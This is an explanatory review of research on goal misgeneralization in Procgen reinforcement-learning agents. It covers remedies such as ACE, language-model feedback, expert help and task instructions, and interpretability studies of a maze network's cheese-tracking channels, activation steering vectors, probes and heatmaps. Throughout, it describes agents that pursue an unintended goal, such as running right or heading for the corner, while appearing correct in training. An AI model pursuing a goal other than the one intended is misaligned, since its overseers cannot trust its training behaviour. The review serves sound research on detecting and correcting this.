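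After the agent had completed 50 million steps of ordinary training, GPT-4 was given some of its runs as text. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable in training. The agent then played mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, and GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these runs. It judged each pair in both orders because it tended to favour the run shown second. These preferences were used to train a reward model, a network that scores each step so that preferred runs get higher totals. The agent then trained for another 25 million steps on the original mazes, with the reward model replacing the game's reward.

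The method improved scores on the test mazes for seven of the ten region sizes, most for size 4. It did not help for size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. The agent returned to these mazes in the last stage of training, and in them even a perfect reward model gives the same reward for pursuing either goal. With larger regions, the cheese is away from the corner in some training mazes, so the ordinary reward already distinguishes the two goals, and the reward model probably strengthens this distinction.

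GPT-4 correctly judged whether the agent reached the cheese in 77% of 100 runs, half of which were successful. It solved only 10% of mazes itself, all of which needed three moves or fewer. Nait El Barj and Sautory find this promising because it suggests that a model can supervise a task it cannot perform. But 77% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and errors in the judgements carry over into the reward model.

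### Asking an expert for help

An agent with the wrong goal can still collect the coin if another agent takes over at the right moment. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and another, the expert, on levels with moved coins. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever it asked for help, the expert's action replaced its own for one timestep.

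Five of the rules for asking for help rely on the agent's action probabilities. One makes the agent ask when its most probable action has an unusually low probability. The others use the probability of the action it chose, the network's raw score for the most probable action, the raw score for the chosen action, or how evenly the probability is spread over all actions. The team set the thresholds using values from ordinary levels. For example, having the agent ask when a value was in the lowest 20% of those seen on ordinary levels led to requests in about 20% of timesteps.

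With each of the five rules, the agent collected more coins than it did alone, even with few requests for help, and no rule was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and rarely when it met the coin. Action probabilities measure the policy's confidence in its next move, and a policy of running right can be as confident beside a coin as anywhere else.

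Trinh and colleagues therefore tried Deep-SVDD, a method for detecting unusual inputs. It trains a network to map familiar images into the smallest possible sphere, then measures how far a new image falls from the centre. Deep-SVDD barely beat the first five rules when given raw images, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. It worked better when given activations from the agent's second-to-last layer.

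Neither version beat asking for help at random with the same probability at every timestep. Random requests did significantly better than the rules based on action probabilities and about as well as Deep-SVDD, probably because many random requests come while the coin is still ahead of the agent.

To see how much better the timing could be, the team trained two controllers directly on levels with moved coins. At each timestep, a controller chose between the agent's action and the expert's. Both collected far more coins than any other method, and more than the expert alone. The controller that saw the image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller that saw only the agent's activations asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, and it tended to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

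Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state may not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, because a controller that can succeed by detecting ledges gains little from learning to use a faint signal from the coin. Hilton and colleagues found a coin detector, but it was in an earlier layer of a different network.

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments, 11 of them from Procgen. They subtracted a penalty from the reward for each request for help. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random was again among the strongest methods.

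Danesh and colleagues made the CoinRun levels harder but did not move the coin, so their test concerns failures of skill. Across the benchmark, rules based on the agent's action scores beat Deep-SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, whereas Deep-SVDD had done better when the coin was moved. Both results would make sense if an agent becomes unsure when its skill fails but stays confident when only its goal is wrong. Danesh and colleagues did not test this explanation.

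### Describing the task in words

Another remedy is to tell the agent in words what its task is. Starace's 2023 master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, treats the reward as a very limited language for describing tasks. A sentence can distinguish two goals that earn the same rewards, so Starace proposes a policy that receives an instruction along with the image. The policy is written π(a | s, Z), where a is the action, s is the state and Z is the instruction.

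The thesis has public code built on BabyAI, a set of grid-based tasks with written instructions such as "go to the key". The thesis reports no CoinRun score to compare with ACE's.

An instruction that carries more information than a reward helps only if the agent learns to use that information. If every training level included the instruction "get the coin" and placed the coin at the far right, the agent could earn full reward by ignoring the instruction and running right. Training therefore has to include instructions that call for different actions in similar situations.

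Instructions may also be unable to express some goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger trained agents in a simple environment where explicit inputs could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and which goal they chose was often inexplicable.

### What each remedy assumes

| Remedy | Extra information | Main assumptions |
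|---|---|---|
| ACE | Unrewarded levels and one human answer | The new levels separate the goals, and one candidate matches the intended goal |
| Language-model feedback | Unrewarded mazes and the model's preferences | The model recognizes success, and some of the training mazes separate the goals |
| Expert help | An expert's actions during use | The expert knows the goal and is available, and the agent asks in time |
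| Instructions | A description of the task | Different instructions require different actions in training |

ACE and language-model feedback both require designers to obtain the new kind of level before they finish training the agent. Expert help does not, but the agent continues to need it for as long as it is in use, because Trinh and colleagues' agent learns nothing from the expert's actions. Their expert was trained with rewards on levels where the coin had been moved, so a real application would need a person or system that already knows what to do in the new situation.

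In CoinRun, anyone who can generate levels with moved coins can also reward the agent for collecting them, which is simpler than any of these remedies. ACE would be most useful where new situations are easy to record but hard to score, and where a person can tell from a pair of examples which goal is right.

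## Inside a network that solves mazes

ACE, expert help and instructions do not involve examining the inside of the agent's network. Mini and colleagues examined the inside of one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese confined to the top-right part of the maze. They changed the agent's behaviour without further training by altering a few activations while the network ran.

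### The network and its mazes

The 15 networks in the collection differ in n, the width, in squares, of the region where the cheese was placed during training. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network with n = 5. It has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, with four times as many channels per layer as the standard Procgen network. By the end of training, it reached the cheese in nearly every episode.

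In these training mazes, the cheese can be in any free square of the top-right 5 by 5 region, so the network has to detect it, at least at close range, rather than just go to the corner. The network with n = 5 often pursues cheese outside that region, which the networks with n = 1 and n = 2 never did. When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top-right corner, and in some mazes it stops somewhere else.

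Alex Turner, who supervised the project, asked readers for predictions before releasing any results. *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, which Turner wrote as TurnTrout, lists three possible descriptions of the network. It might plan towards a single objective, have several goals that become active in different contexts, or do something stranger than either. Four readers who answered gave the single objective a probability of 10% or less. They disagreed about the other two, with probabilities for the "stranger" option ranging from 30% to 99%.

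### Which mazes lead to the cheese

In some mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so you can't tell the mouse's goal from its route. Mini and colleagues therefore looked at mazes with a decision square, the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. They sampled 10,000 mazes and discarded those without one or with the cheese in the training region. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

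Anyone who always predicts "cheese" would therefore be right 71.4% of the time. To do better, the team fitted logistic regressions, which estimate the probability of an outcome from a weighted sum of features. They tried 11 features of the maze and kept three whose effects stayed in the same direction across many versions of the analysis:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
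- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances is larger. Together they predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, which removes a little over a third of the errors. The table shows what happens when one of them is left out.

| Features used | Accuracy (%) |
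|---|---|
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4 |
| All three | 82.4 |
| Without steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9 |
| Without straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7 |
| Without straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9 |

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. This would be surprising if the agent weighed two rewards by how long each takes to reach, because at the decision square it would compare the steps to the cheese with the steps to the corner, and the distance between the two places would be irrelevant.

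The evidence for an effect of the other straight-line distance, from the decision square to the cheese, is weaker. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese attracts the mouse, even after allowing for the number of steps. But the straight-line distance and the number of steps are strongly correlated (0.886), so a regression can't easily separate their effects. Peli Grietzer, who did the statistical work, reported low confidence in this effect. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping this distance from the model did not reduce accuracy. The team also fitted the same model to 13 of the networks, n = 3 to n = 15. Both other features had the expected effect in every network, but this distance had no effect in three of them and the opposite effect in one.

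The number of steps could matter only because the mouse samples its actions, so a longer path gives it more chances to take a wrong turn. Grietzer tested this by editing mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances fixed. The mouse became less likely to take even the first step towards the cheese, which later mistakes cannot explain.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

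The team next looked for the parts of the network that carry information about the cheese. They concentrated on a layer about halfway through, after the first residual block of the second main block. This layer has 128 channels and 32,768 activations. According to the forum post by Mini and colleagues that preceded the paper, Grietzer looked through these channels and found the first one that tracks the cheese, channel 55. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly but reliably less drawn to the cheese, with no other visible effect. By moving the cheese around and watching the activations, the team found 11 such channels, including channel 55.

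A channel that follows the cheese might also carry other information, such as the position of nearby walls. Mini and colleagues tested this by resampling. They copied the 11 channels' activations from one maze and inserted them while the network processed another. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should leave the mouse's behaviour unchanged, and activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese were there.

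Across 200 mazes, inserting activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the action changed in 11% of cases. The channels therefore influence the mouse largely through the cheese's location, but the 11% suggests that they also carry other information. It is unclear how high the 40% should be, because the correct first step is often the same for two different cheese locations.

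In a second test, the team compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random. They measured the average change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes.

| Channels resampled | Cheese in same place (%) | Cheese in random place (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| 11 random other channels | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The cheese's location matters only for the cheese-tracking channels, as expected. But even when the cheese stays in the same place, resampling these channels changes behaviour more than resampling the random channels does. Mini and colleagues found this result weaker than their hypothesis implies. They suggest that they may have picked channels that influence the mouse's actions unusually strongly. The measure also averages over many squares where the mouse's choice of move matters little, so it can hide a large change at one important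 junction.

### Steering the mouse with one activation

If the network uses channel 55 to locate the cheese, a false signal in that channel should draw the mouse to a place with no cheese. The team set a single activation in the channel to +5.5, at the position corresponding to a chosen square, and ran the rest of the network as usual. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

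To measure this, Mini and colleagues needed a score that would not automatically fall as the target got further away. They took the one shortest path from the start to the target and calculated

P = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1})]^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes the correct action a in situation s. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities. If a path has three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their product is 0.216 and the score is its cube root, 0.6.

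The team removed the cheese from the mazes and targeted every free square in turn. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647. Editing all 11 channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, gave 0.695. These scores are not success rates. For a square ten steps away with a score of 0.695, the mouse has about a 2.6% chance of walking there without a wrong action or pause, though it may still arrive after a detour.

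The edits work best when the target square is near the path from the bottom-left start to the top-right corner, and less well further from it. They raise the score at every distance but do not remove the agent's tendency to head for the corner. Turner roughly estimated, without a systematic count, that editing 11 activations succeeds about half the time for targets in the top left and 14% of the time for those in the bottom right.

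Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other circuits for finding cheese, outside the 11 channels. Hilton and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about CoinRun, where removing the buzzsaw direction only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. The edits themselves could also explain some of the gap in the maze, because one large number in a channel only crudely imitates the activations that real cheese produces.

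### Adding and subtracting activation vectors

The team's first successful edit did not depend on knowing which channels mattered. They ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at the start both times. The difference between the two sets of activations is the cheese vector, a list of 32,768 numbers:

v = A(maze with cheese) − A(maze without cheese)

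At every later step in the maze, they replaced the activations A with A + αv. With α = −1, this subtracts the cheese vector. At the starting square, the result is exactly the activations for a maze without cheese, so the mouse must act as if there were none. At other squares the activations are different, so the subtraction is not guaranteed to work.

In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector usually made the mouse substantially less likely to step towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse behave incoherently instead, so the effect does not come from disturbing the network in general.

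The top-right vector comes from a different pair of mazes. The team changed the walls so that the mouse could reach a higher square in the top-right corner, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the extreme top right, even in some mazes where it normally stopped short.

| Operation | Effect on the mouse at decision squares |
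|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to head for the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | Little change |
| Add the top-right vector | More likely to head for the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | Little change |

Grietzer proposed an explanation for the first half of this asymmetry. Subtracting the cheese vector may stop the network from detecting cheese at one location, while adding it would strengthen a signal that is already clear, which may have no effect. If so, a cheese vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in nearly the same place. The team found that the vector transfers when the two locations are within about two squares. In several mazes, subtracting the vector produced the same behaviour as removing the cheese from the image, but in a few others it did not, so the explanation is incomplete.

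The asymmetry may also be less general than the table suggests, since adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in at least one maze for the network with n = 6. The team could not explain why subtracting the top-right vector has so little effect.

Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at the same time made the mouse ignore the cheese and head for the corner. The top-right vector often works in mazes other than the one it came from. Multiplying it by a larger number sometimes strengthens the effect, but too large a number destroys the mouse's ability to navigate.

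The change that Hilton and colleagues made to the weights in CoinRun weakened the response to buzzsaws wherever they appeared, whereas a cheese vector affects cheese in one small area. But finding a cheese vector takes only two runs of the network and no optimization. Because the method is so simple, Mini and colleagues conjectured that similar vectors could change the behaviour of much larger models, and Turner and several of the team later tested the idea on language models.

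### Where the cheese and the corner become directions

The cheese-tracking channels are halfway through the network, so they do not show how it turns a location into a move. A follow-up project on the same network examined the last convolutional layer, just before the network combines everything into action probabilities. It began with two mazes that differ by one wall, so that the mouse must go up to reach the cheese in the first and right in the second. Channel 121 had a much higher total activation in the first maze, and the same pattern appeared in rotated and randomly generated mazes. Channel 73 behaved the same way for moves to the right.

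When the cheese is in the training region, a high total in one of these channels reliably indicates the direction of the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, a high total often indicates the direction of the corner instead. The project tested channel 73 in large mazes, with the mouse at a decision square and the channel's total above 30. The cheese lay to the right in 98% of cases when it was in the training region, but in only 33% when it was outside, with the corner to the right in the rest. The mouse went right 98% of the time in both groups.

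The layers after these channels therefore seem to do the same thing in familiar and unfamiliar mazes, but in unfamiliar mazes a strong signal for "right" may no longer lead to the cheese. This places at least part of the misgeneralization at or before the last convolutional layer, but it does not explain why the channels respond to the route to the corner.

To test whether channel 121 affects the mouse's actions, the project set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of mazes, up from 40%. This confirms that the channel pushes the mouse upwards. Setting it to zero is not a general fix, because the mouse rarely needs to go up in these mazes, and weakening that tendency would help whatever its cause. In one of the original mazes, the mouse still headed for the cheese after 16 of the most relevant channels were switched off,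 so the information is spread over many channels.

### Testing for a habit of moving up

An agent that prefers the top-right corner might just have learned to go up and right whenever it can. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this on a maze network from the same collection. In a maze without cheese, the mouse moved up with a probability of more than 80%, which is consistent with either a habit of moving up or a goal of reaching the corner. They then built a maze where the mouse could go up or left, and left led to the corner. It went left with a probability of 96%.

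Trim and Grayston also considered whether the corner was a subgoal, a place the mouse visits before going on to the cheese. In one maze, the mouse set off towards the corner even though the cheese lay in the opposite direction. But when they placed the mouse in the corner, with a straightforward path left to the cheese, the probability that it went left was less than 10%, and the probability that it went down was about 51%. This counts against the idea that reaching the corner makes the mouse start looking for the cheese. Each of these tests used a single hand-made maze, so the behaviour they show may not be typical of the network.

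Trim and Grayston also built two tools for studying whole layers. Feature maps show one channel at a time, which can hide a pattern that depends on several channels. They treated each position in a layer as a point, with one coordinate for each channel, and grouped points with similar values. PixCol colours the image by group, and NDSP displays the points from different angles so that a researcher can correct the groups by hand.

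The method worked well on the first layer, where the groups corresponded to the mouse, the cheese, straight paths and different kinds of corner. No single channel there had stood out as a detector for the mouse or the cheese. At the layer that contains channel 55, the results were hard to interpret, and one automatic method put most positions into a single group and many of the others each into a group of its own. Looking for channels whose activations move with the cheese, as Mini and colleagues did, was far more informative at that layer.

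### Several goals, or one complicated rule

Mini and colleagues interpret the network as having several goals that depend on context. They draw on shard theory, which holds that training produces separate influences on behaviour, called shards, and that each shard is stronger in situations like those in which it led to reward. In training, moving towards the cheese earned a reward only when the cheese was near the corner, and the mouse was usually close to the cheese by the time it had to choose. Shard theory therefore predicts that the cheese will attract the mouse more strongly when it is near the corner or near the mouse, which roughly matches the regression results.

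The team at first expected the mouse to have only two goals, the cheese and the corner, and dismissed mazes where it went to neither as exceptions. In the forum post, Mini and colleagues call this a mistake and describe the mouse's goals as richer than a combination of the two.

A simpler alternative is that the mouse has a habit of heading up and right and a tendency to approach nearby cheese. One of the readers who made predictions in advance described almost exactly this. The simplest form of the habit would soon get the mouse stuck, and Trim and Grayston's test contradicts it, because the mouse turned left to get to the corner. But a version in which the mouse can plan a route to the top right, and turns aside for nearby cheese, is harder to distinguish from two goals. The direction channels in the last layer do not show which explanation is right, because any maze-solving network has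 to convert its goal into moves at some point.

The training rewards do not settle the question either. Turner argued that going to the corner could not be the goal training selected, because doing so often earns no reward. His argument rules out the corner as the network's only goal, but not a two-part rule of going to the corner region and then looking for the cheese.

Grietzer considered whether the mouse could be maximizing one fixed measure of value. A fixed reward for the cheese and another for the corner, both discounted by the number of steps, would not explain why the straight-line distance between them matters so much. That distance might matter if the mouse gained value every turn according to how close it was to the corner, plus a constant amount while it shared a square with the cheese, and did not take into account that reaching the cheese ends the episode. Cheese close to the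 corner would then be more attractive, because the mouse could collect both kinds of value at once. Grietzer doubted that this measure would predict the mouse's choices in detail but had not tested it.

The activation edits also have more than one interpretation. One commenter asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation when it might only encode where the cheese is. Another suggested that the top-right vector makes the network treat the corner as easier to reach without changing how much it values the corner. Turner replied to the first objection that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the calculation draws the mouse to the cheese, including the part that locates it. By that definition, changing the cheese's apparent location changes the goal. The edits show that the channels affect where the mouse goes, but both interpretations predict the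 same movements.

The experiments support the conclusion that this network responds to both the cheese and the corner, that the balance between them depends on the maze's layout, and that an experimenter can shift that balance by changing activations. This conclusion is narrower than either side's preferred account. The data do not fit a fixed preference for one of the two places, weighed only by the number of steps.

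It is less certain that other agents would behave the same way. One commenter under Grietzer's post thought the mixed behaviour came from a weak training method, and offered an even bet that an agent trained with Dreamer would reach the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes. Turner expected a lower figure. A network with a quarter as many channels per layer also learned to reach the cheese in training, which suggests the network studied here was large enough for the task. Even the network with n = 15 sometimes went to the corner instead. The commenter also proposed scattering the same number of possible cheese locations across the whole maze, and Turner agreed this might well produce a mouse that seeks cheese more generally.

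Grietzer suggested a sharper test of whether one fixed measure of value could describe the mouse. If it could, the mouse's preference between the cheese and the corner should not reverse just because the mouse has moved along its chosen route. Grietzer suspected that the mouse's priorities do change with its location. Maps of the action probabilities at every square could establish this, because they show whether the mouse would continue towards the same place from each point on its route. Statistics from decision squares record only one choice in each maze, which is too little to establish it.

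## Reading Procgen agents through simulated episodes, clusters and heatmaps

The maze network that Mini and colleagues edited has no memory, so they could study it one image at a time. Other researchers have examined agents with memory, or looked for patterns across thousands of images. Some of their methods show only that a pattern inside the network appears alongside an object or a behaviour, not whether the agent uses it. With other methods, researchers change the pattern and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted, as in the buzzsaw edit in *Understanding RL Vision*.

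### Why an agent with memory needs whole episodes

A recurrent agent passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each timestep to the next. Its action therefore depends on earlier images as well as the current one, so a single image can't explain it. *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, a talk by Chiswick, Braun and colleagues that Lee Sharkey presented, describes a method for interpreting a recurrent CoinRun agent. *Saliency as causality* is an unfinished write-up of the same project.

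The agent's surroundings can also act as a memory. In the draft's example, an agent presses a light switch and the light then activates its visual neurons, although no connection inside the network links the two events. Similarly, a jump in CoinRun determines what the agent sees several timesteps later.

Attribution and feature visualization both rely on gradients, which trace an effect back to its causes through a network. Gradients can't trace an effect back through the game, because the game is an ordinary program that doesn't provide them. Adjusting the pixels of each image separately doesn't help either, since the resulting sequence would no longer follow the game's rules.

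An earlier method, in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), trained a network to generate game images and searched it for situations of interest, such as very high or very low reward. The method produced single images, so it could not show how behaviour unfolds over time.

### A simulated CoinRun

Sharkey's team replaced the game with a neural network that imitates it. The method has three steps:

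1. Train a variational autoencoder on recorded play. One part of it, the encoder, compresses a sequence into a short list of numbers, z. The other part, the decoder, turns z back into an episode.
2. Put the trained agent inside the decoder with its weights frozen. The simulator draws an image, the agent chooses an action, and the simulator draws the next image.
3. Choose a quantity f to maximize, and repeatedly adjust z to increase it:

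z ← z + η ∇f(z)

Here ∇f(z) is the gradient of f with respect to z, and η is the size of each adjustment. Since z describes a whole episode, the result is a sequence of images and actions.

The simulator has to learn the game's rules rather than the agent's habits. To check this, the team replaced the agent with an untrained one and, separately, with a program that always jumps right. The simulated game remained roughly realistic in both cases.

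Chiswick and colleagues generated episodes with high or low value estimates, with estimates that rose or fell between the first half and the second, or with a chosen series of actions. They also maximized the activation of single neurons in the hidden state, but most of these neurons were hard to interpret. Directions, which combine several neurons that tend to vary together, gave more meaningful episodes, but the draft has only a placeholder where it should list what the directions represent.

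The team then used gradients to find what caused particular actions. In one set of episodes, the agent jumped over a buzzsaw at the 20th timestep. Both the image of the buzzsaw and a direction that responds to buzzsaws contributed to the jump.

### Swapping a buzzsaw for a box

The strongest evidence comes from an intervention. Whenever the hidden state moved in the buzzsaw direction, the team moved it in the box direction instead. The altered agent jumped onto buzzsaws much more often. Boxes are safe to land on, so this is what one would expect if the agent uses these directions to tell the two objects apart.

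The draft gives no figures for this, only a note that statistics are still to come. The deaths also seem to have occurred in simulated episodes, so errors in the simulator could have affected them. In a second swap, the direction for a plain chasm replaced the direction for a chasm containing an island. According to the draft, the agent then jumped to its death more often, as if it expected to land on an island. This result is harder to interpret, because that explanation fits the opposite replacement better.

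The team also gave the simulator only black backgrounds, and its episodes sometimes continued after the character had reached the coin. A simulator of this size seemed unable to model CaveFlyer, which has more complicated movement. The simulated agent always took its most probable action instead of sampling, a difference that had sharply lowered agents' scores in Miner.

The draft proposes searching the simulator for situations that the agent values highly but people consider bad, and then retraining the agent there. To help with goal misgeneralization, the simulator would have to generate episodes that reveal the wrong goal. A simulator trained only on ordinary CoinRun is unlikely to do this, because its training data never includes a coin away from the end of a level.

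### Grouping moments by behaviour

Researchers can also group the situations an agent meets by how its network represents them. *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2025) studies these groups in the Procgen games Ninja, Jumper and FruitBot.

The usual tool for this is t-SNE, which draws a two-dimensional map where similar items lie close together. Researchers apply it after training and then have to mark out the groups by hand. The map can change considerably with the number of items and the random seed.

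Zhang and colleagues instead built the grouping into the agent and trained it together with the policy. A small network reduces the features of each image to a point on a two-dimensional map. A vector quantizer then assigns the point to one of eight clusters. The policy receives the cluster's code along with the original features. A control factor keeps the clusters' influence small early in training, when they could disrupt learning. The agents scored about as well as ordinary PPO agents, and the map stayed stable when the team halved the number of images or changed the seed.

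The clusters correspond to short pieces of behaviour. In Ninja, for instance, one contains moments when the character makes small jumps, and another contains moments when it touches the mushroom. The same clusters recur across episodes. Fifteen people rated whether the moments in a cluster showed the same skill, whether they matched its description and whether the clusters helped explain the agent's decisions. Average ratings ranged from about 4.1 to 4.5 out of 5.

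Images of the same behaviour may end up in the same cluster just because they look alike. This is a serious problem in Atari games with a fixed scene, where two visits to the same place produce nearly identical images. In Procgen, however, two small jumps in different levels can have few pixels in common. The earlier version of the paper, *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (2024), also compares pixel distances for trained and untrained networks. An untrained network is a useful control because it has learned nothing about the game and can group images only by appearance.

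The ratings show that people find the clusters coherent, but not that the agent depends on them. The policy receives the original features along with each cluster's code, so it could largely ignore the code. A more direct test would be to give the policy the wrong code and see whether its actions change. The added components may also have partly produced the clusters, in which case the clusters would reveal less about ordinary PPO agents.

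The clusters are also of limited use for finding an agent's goal. They describe what the character is doing, and a CoinRun agent runs and jumps in much the same way whether its goal is to reach the coin or only to move right.

### Five heatmaps of CoinRun

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) uses two kinds of heatmap to compare five CoinRun agents. Grad-CAM weights the channels of a convolutional layer by their effect on the output and sums them, which gives a coarse map. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the previous layer's activations, then repeats this layer by layer back to the individual pixels.

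One agent used PPO and another used DQN, which estimates the value of each action. Two others, ICM and RND, received an extra curiosity reward, which was larger in situations they predicted badly. The fifth combined PPO and RND with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Pandev made heatmaps at five points in training, from the start to 995,000 steps.

The highlighted area covered 37.6% of the image for ICM, 31.5% for PPO and 28.1% for DQN. Pandev concludes that curiosity leads to broader attention and better internal representations.

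The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. Each agent trained on only 10 levels for 1 million steps, far less than even the easy version of the standard Procgen test uses. Agents can memorize 10 levels, and in Hilton and colleagues' experiments even 100 were too few to produce interpretable features. Pandev used one game and one set of training settings, and reported no scores on unseen levels.

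A broad heatmap isn't necessarily a good sign. In Santos and colleagues' comparison, the specialized agent had the broader highlights. Pandev describes DQN's highlighted areas as narrow in one passage and as broad and diffuse in another. ICM had the best interpretability scores, but PPO and the transformer agent earned the highest rewards.

Some of those scores come from a separate autoencoder, not the agents' networks. To assess internal representations, Pandev trained the autoencoder on the images each agent had encountered and measured how neatly the autoencoder's codes formed clusters. These scores depend on where the agent went and what the autoencoder learned. An agent that often gets stuck in one place would supply different images from one that explores, whatever its network represents.

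Heatmaps also show only that the highlighted pixels affect the network's output, not whether they attract the mouse. In one maze, Trim and Grayston's heatmap for a misgeneralizing network strongly highlighted the area near the cheese, yet the mouse moved the opposite way. A heatmap also depends on which output it is made for. The network has 15 outputs but only five different effects, and seven of the outputs do nothing, so Trim and Grayston sometimes combined the maps for all the outputs that move the mouse in the same direction.

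### Finding the cheese with a probe

A linear probe tests whether a network's activations contain specific information. Researchers train it to predict a fact, such as whether the cheese is in a certain square, from a weighted sum of the activations. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) argue that probes and attribution reveal only correlations and allow only coarse control, and they propose a network whose calculations are easier to trace.

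Their network, Bimpala, is a simplified IMPALA network. In most convolutional networks, each layer applies a filter and then replaces negative results with zero. Bimpala applies two filters, u and v, and multiplies the results. If x is the list of numbers in one patch of the input, the output of a channel is

(u · x)(v · x) = Σ_i λ_i (f_i · x)²

The right-hand side expresses the product as a weighted sum of squared responses to new filters f_i, called eigenfilters, with coefficients λ_i. Researchers can calculate the eigenfilters and coefficients from the network's weights without running the network. Bimpala learned Maze, Heist, Plunder and Dodgeball about as well as a similar ordinary network, and sometimes better.

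Oozeer and colleagues trained probes to detect cheese in one particular square, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without any. The probes were almost perfect in most layers, including the first, with F1 scores (which penalize both missed and false detections) of 99.88% or more. The cheese is a distinctive patch of yellow in the image, so a probe can detect it even if the network never uses the information.

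They then looked for the eigenfilters that contribute to the probe's main direction. One responded most strongly to the cheese but also to other patterns, and another reduced the response to those other patterns, so the two together work as a cheese detector.

To test which parts matter, Oozeer and colleagues removed eigenfilters and ran the agent in 20 mazes. Keeping two per channel fully restored its performance, but this removes nothing, because the product of two filters never has more than two eigenfilters with nonzero weights. When they kept only one, the agent still solved the maze but made some wrong moves. In the final layer, one component per action was enough to solve nearly every maze. These tests show how much of the network the agent needs to solve mazes, but not whether it needs the cheese detector, since the team did not remove that detector on its own.

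### Choosing among keys in Heist

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarizes a University of Cape Town master's thesis that uses probes and more direct interventions to study an agent playing Heist. Its author trained a network with five convolutional layers, modelled on Hilton and colleagues' simplified one, for about 800 million steps on unlimited levels. The agent mastered the game, in which it needs the blue key, then the green, then the red.

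Probes tried to predict the agent's next target and the direction in which it should move. The table gives their accuracy in each layer.

| Layer | Next target (%) | Direction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional (conv1a) | 20.0 | 25.1 |
| conv2a | 96.6 | 42.7 |
| conv3a | 99.3 | 63.6 |
| conv4a | 97.6 | 51.7 |
| First fully connected (fc1) | 87.5 | 62.9 |
| fc2 | 76.8 | 67.3 |
| fc3 | 20.4 | 21.1 |

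The thesis concludes that the convolutional layers identify the target and the later layers turn it into a movement. The evidence for the second stage is weak, because direction is only slightly easier to predict from fc2 than from conv3a. The probe on the first layer probably failed because of how it was trained, not because the layer lacks the information. Several single channels there detect a particular key with more than 90% accuracy, and a probe with access to the whole layer could use them.

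The interventions used a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. Without intervention, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time, even though it could have gone straight to the gem. Adding 4.8 to every activation in conv4a made it go for the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still navigate, but the author could not predict which number would lead to which object.

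Watching the activations over whole episodes suggests a possible explanation. Strongly negative activations mark the regions the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects each object. Raising all the activations may therefore imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone. This doesn't explain why lowering them leads the agent to the red key.

The author tested the idea by setting the activations for three arms of the maze to zero. The agent then always went to the remaining arm, whatever objects the other three contained. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough. This is good evidence that the agent uses the information stored at those positions, but weaker evidence that negative activations in particular mark places to visit, because setting a region to zero erases everything those channels record about it.

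The maze network had channels that followed the cheese, but the Heist network used the same channels for all four objects, at different levels of activation. The author used sparse autoencoders to check whether these shared channels would separate into one feature per object, and they did not. Autoencoders with four times as many features as channels preserved nearly all of the agent's performance, but single features could still redirect the agent towards several objects. Most of these redirections required values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so they are weak evidence of how the agent normally chooses.

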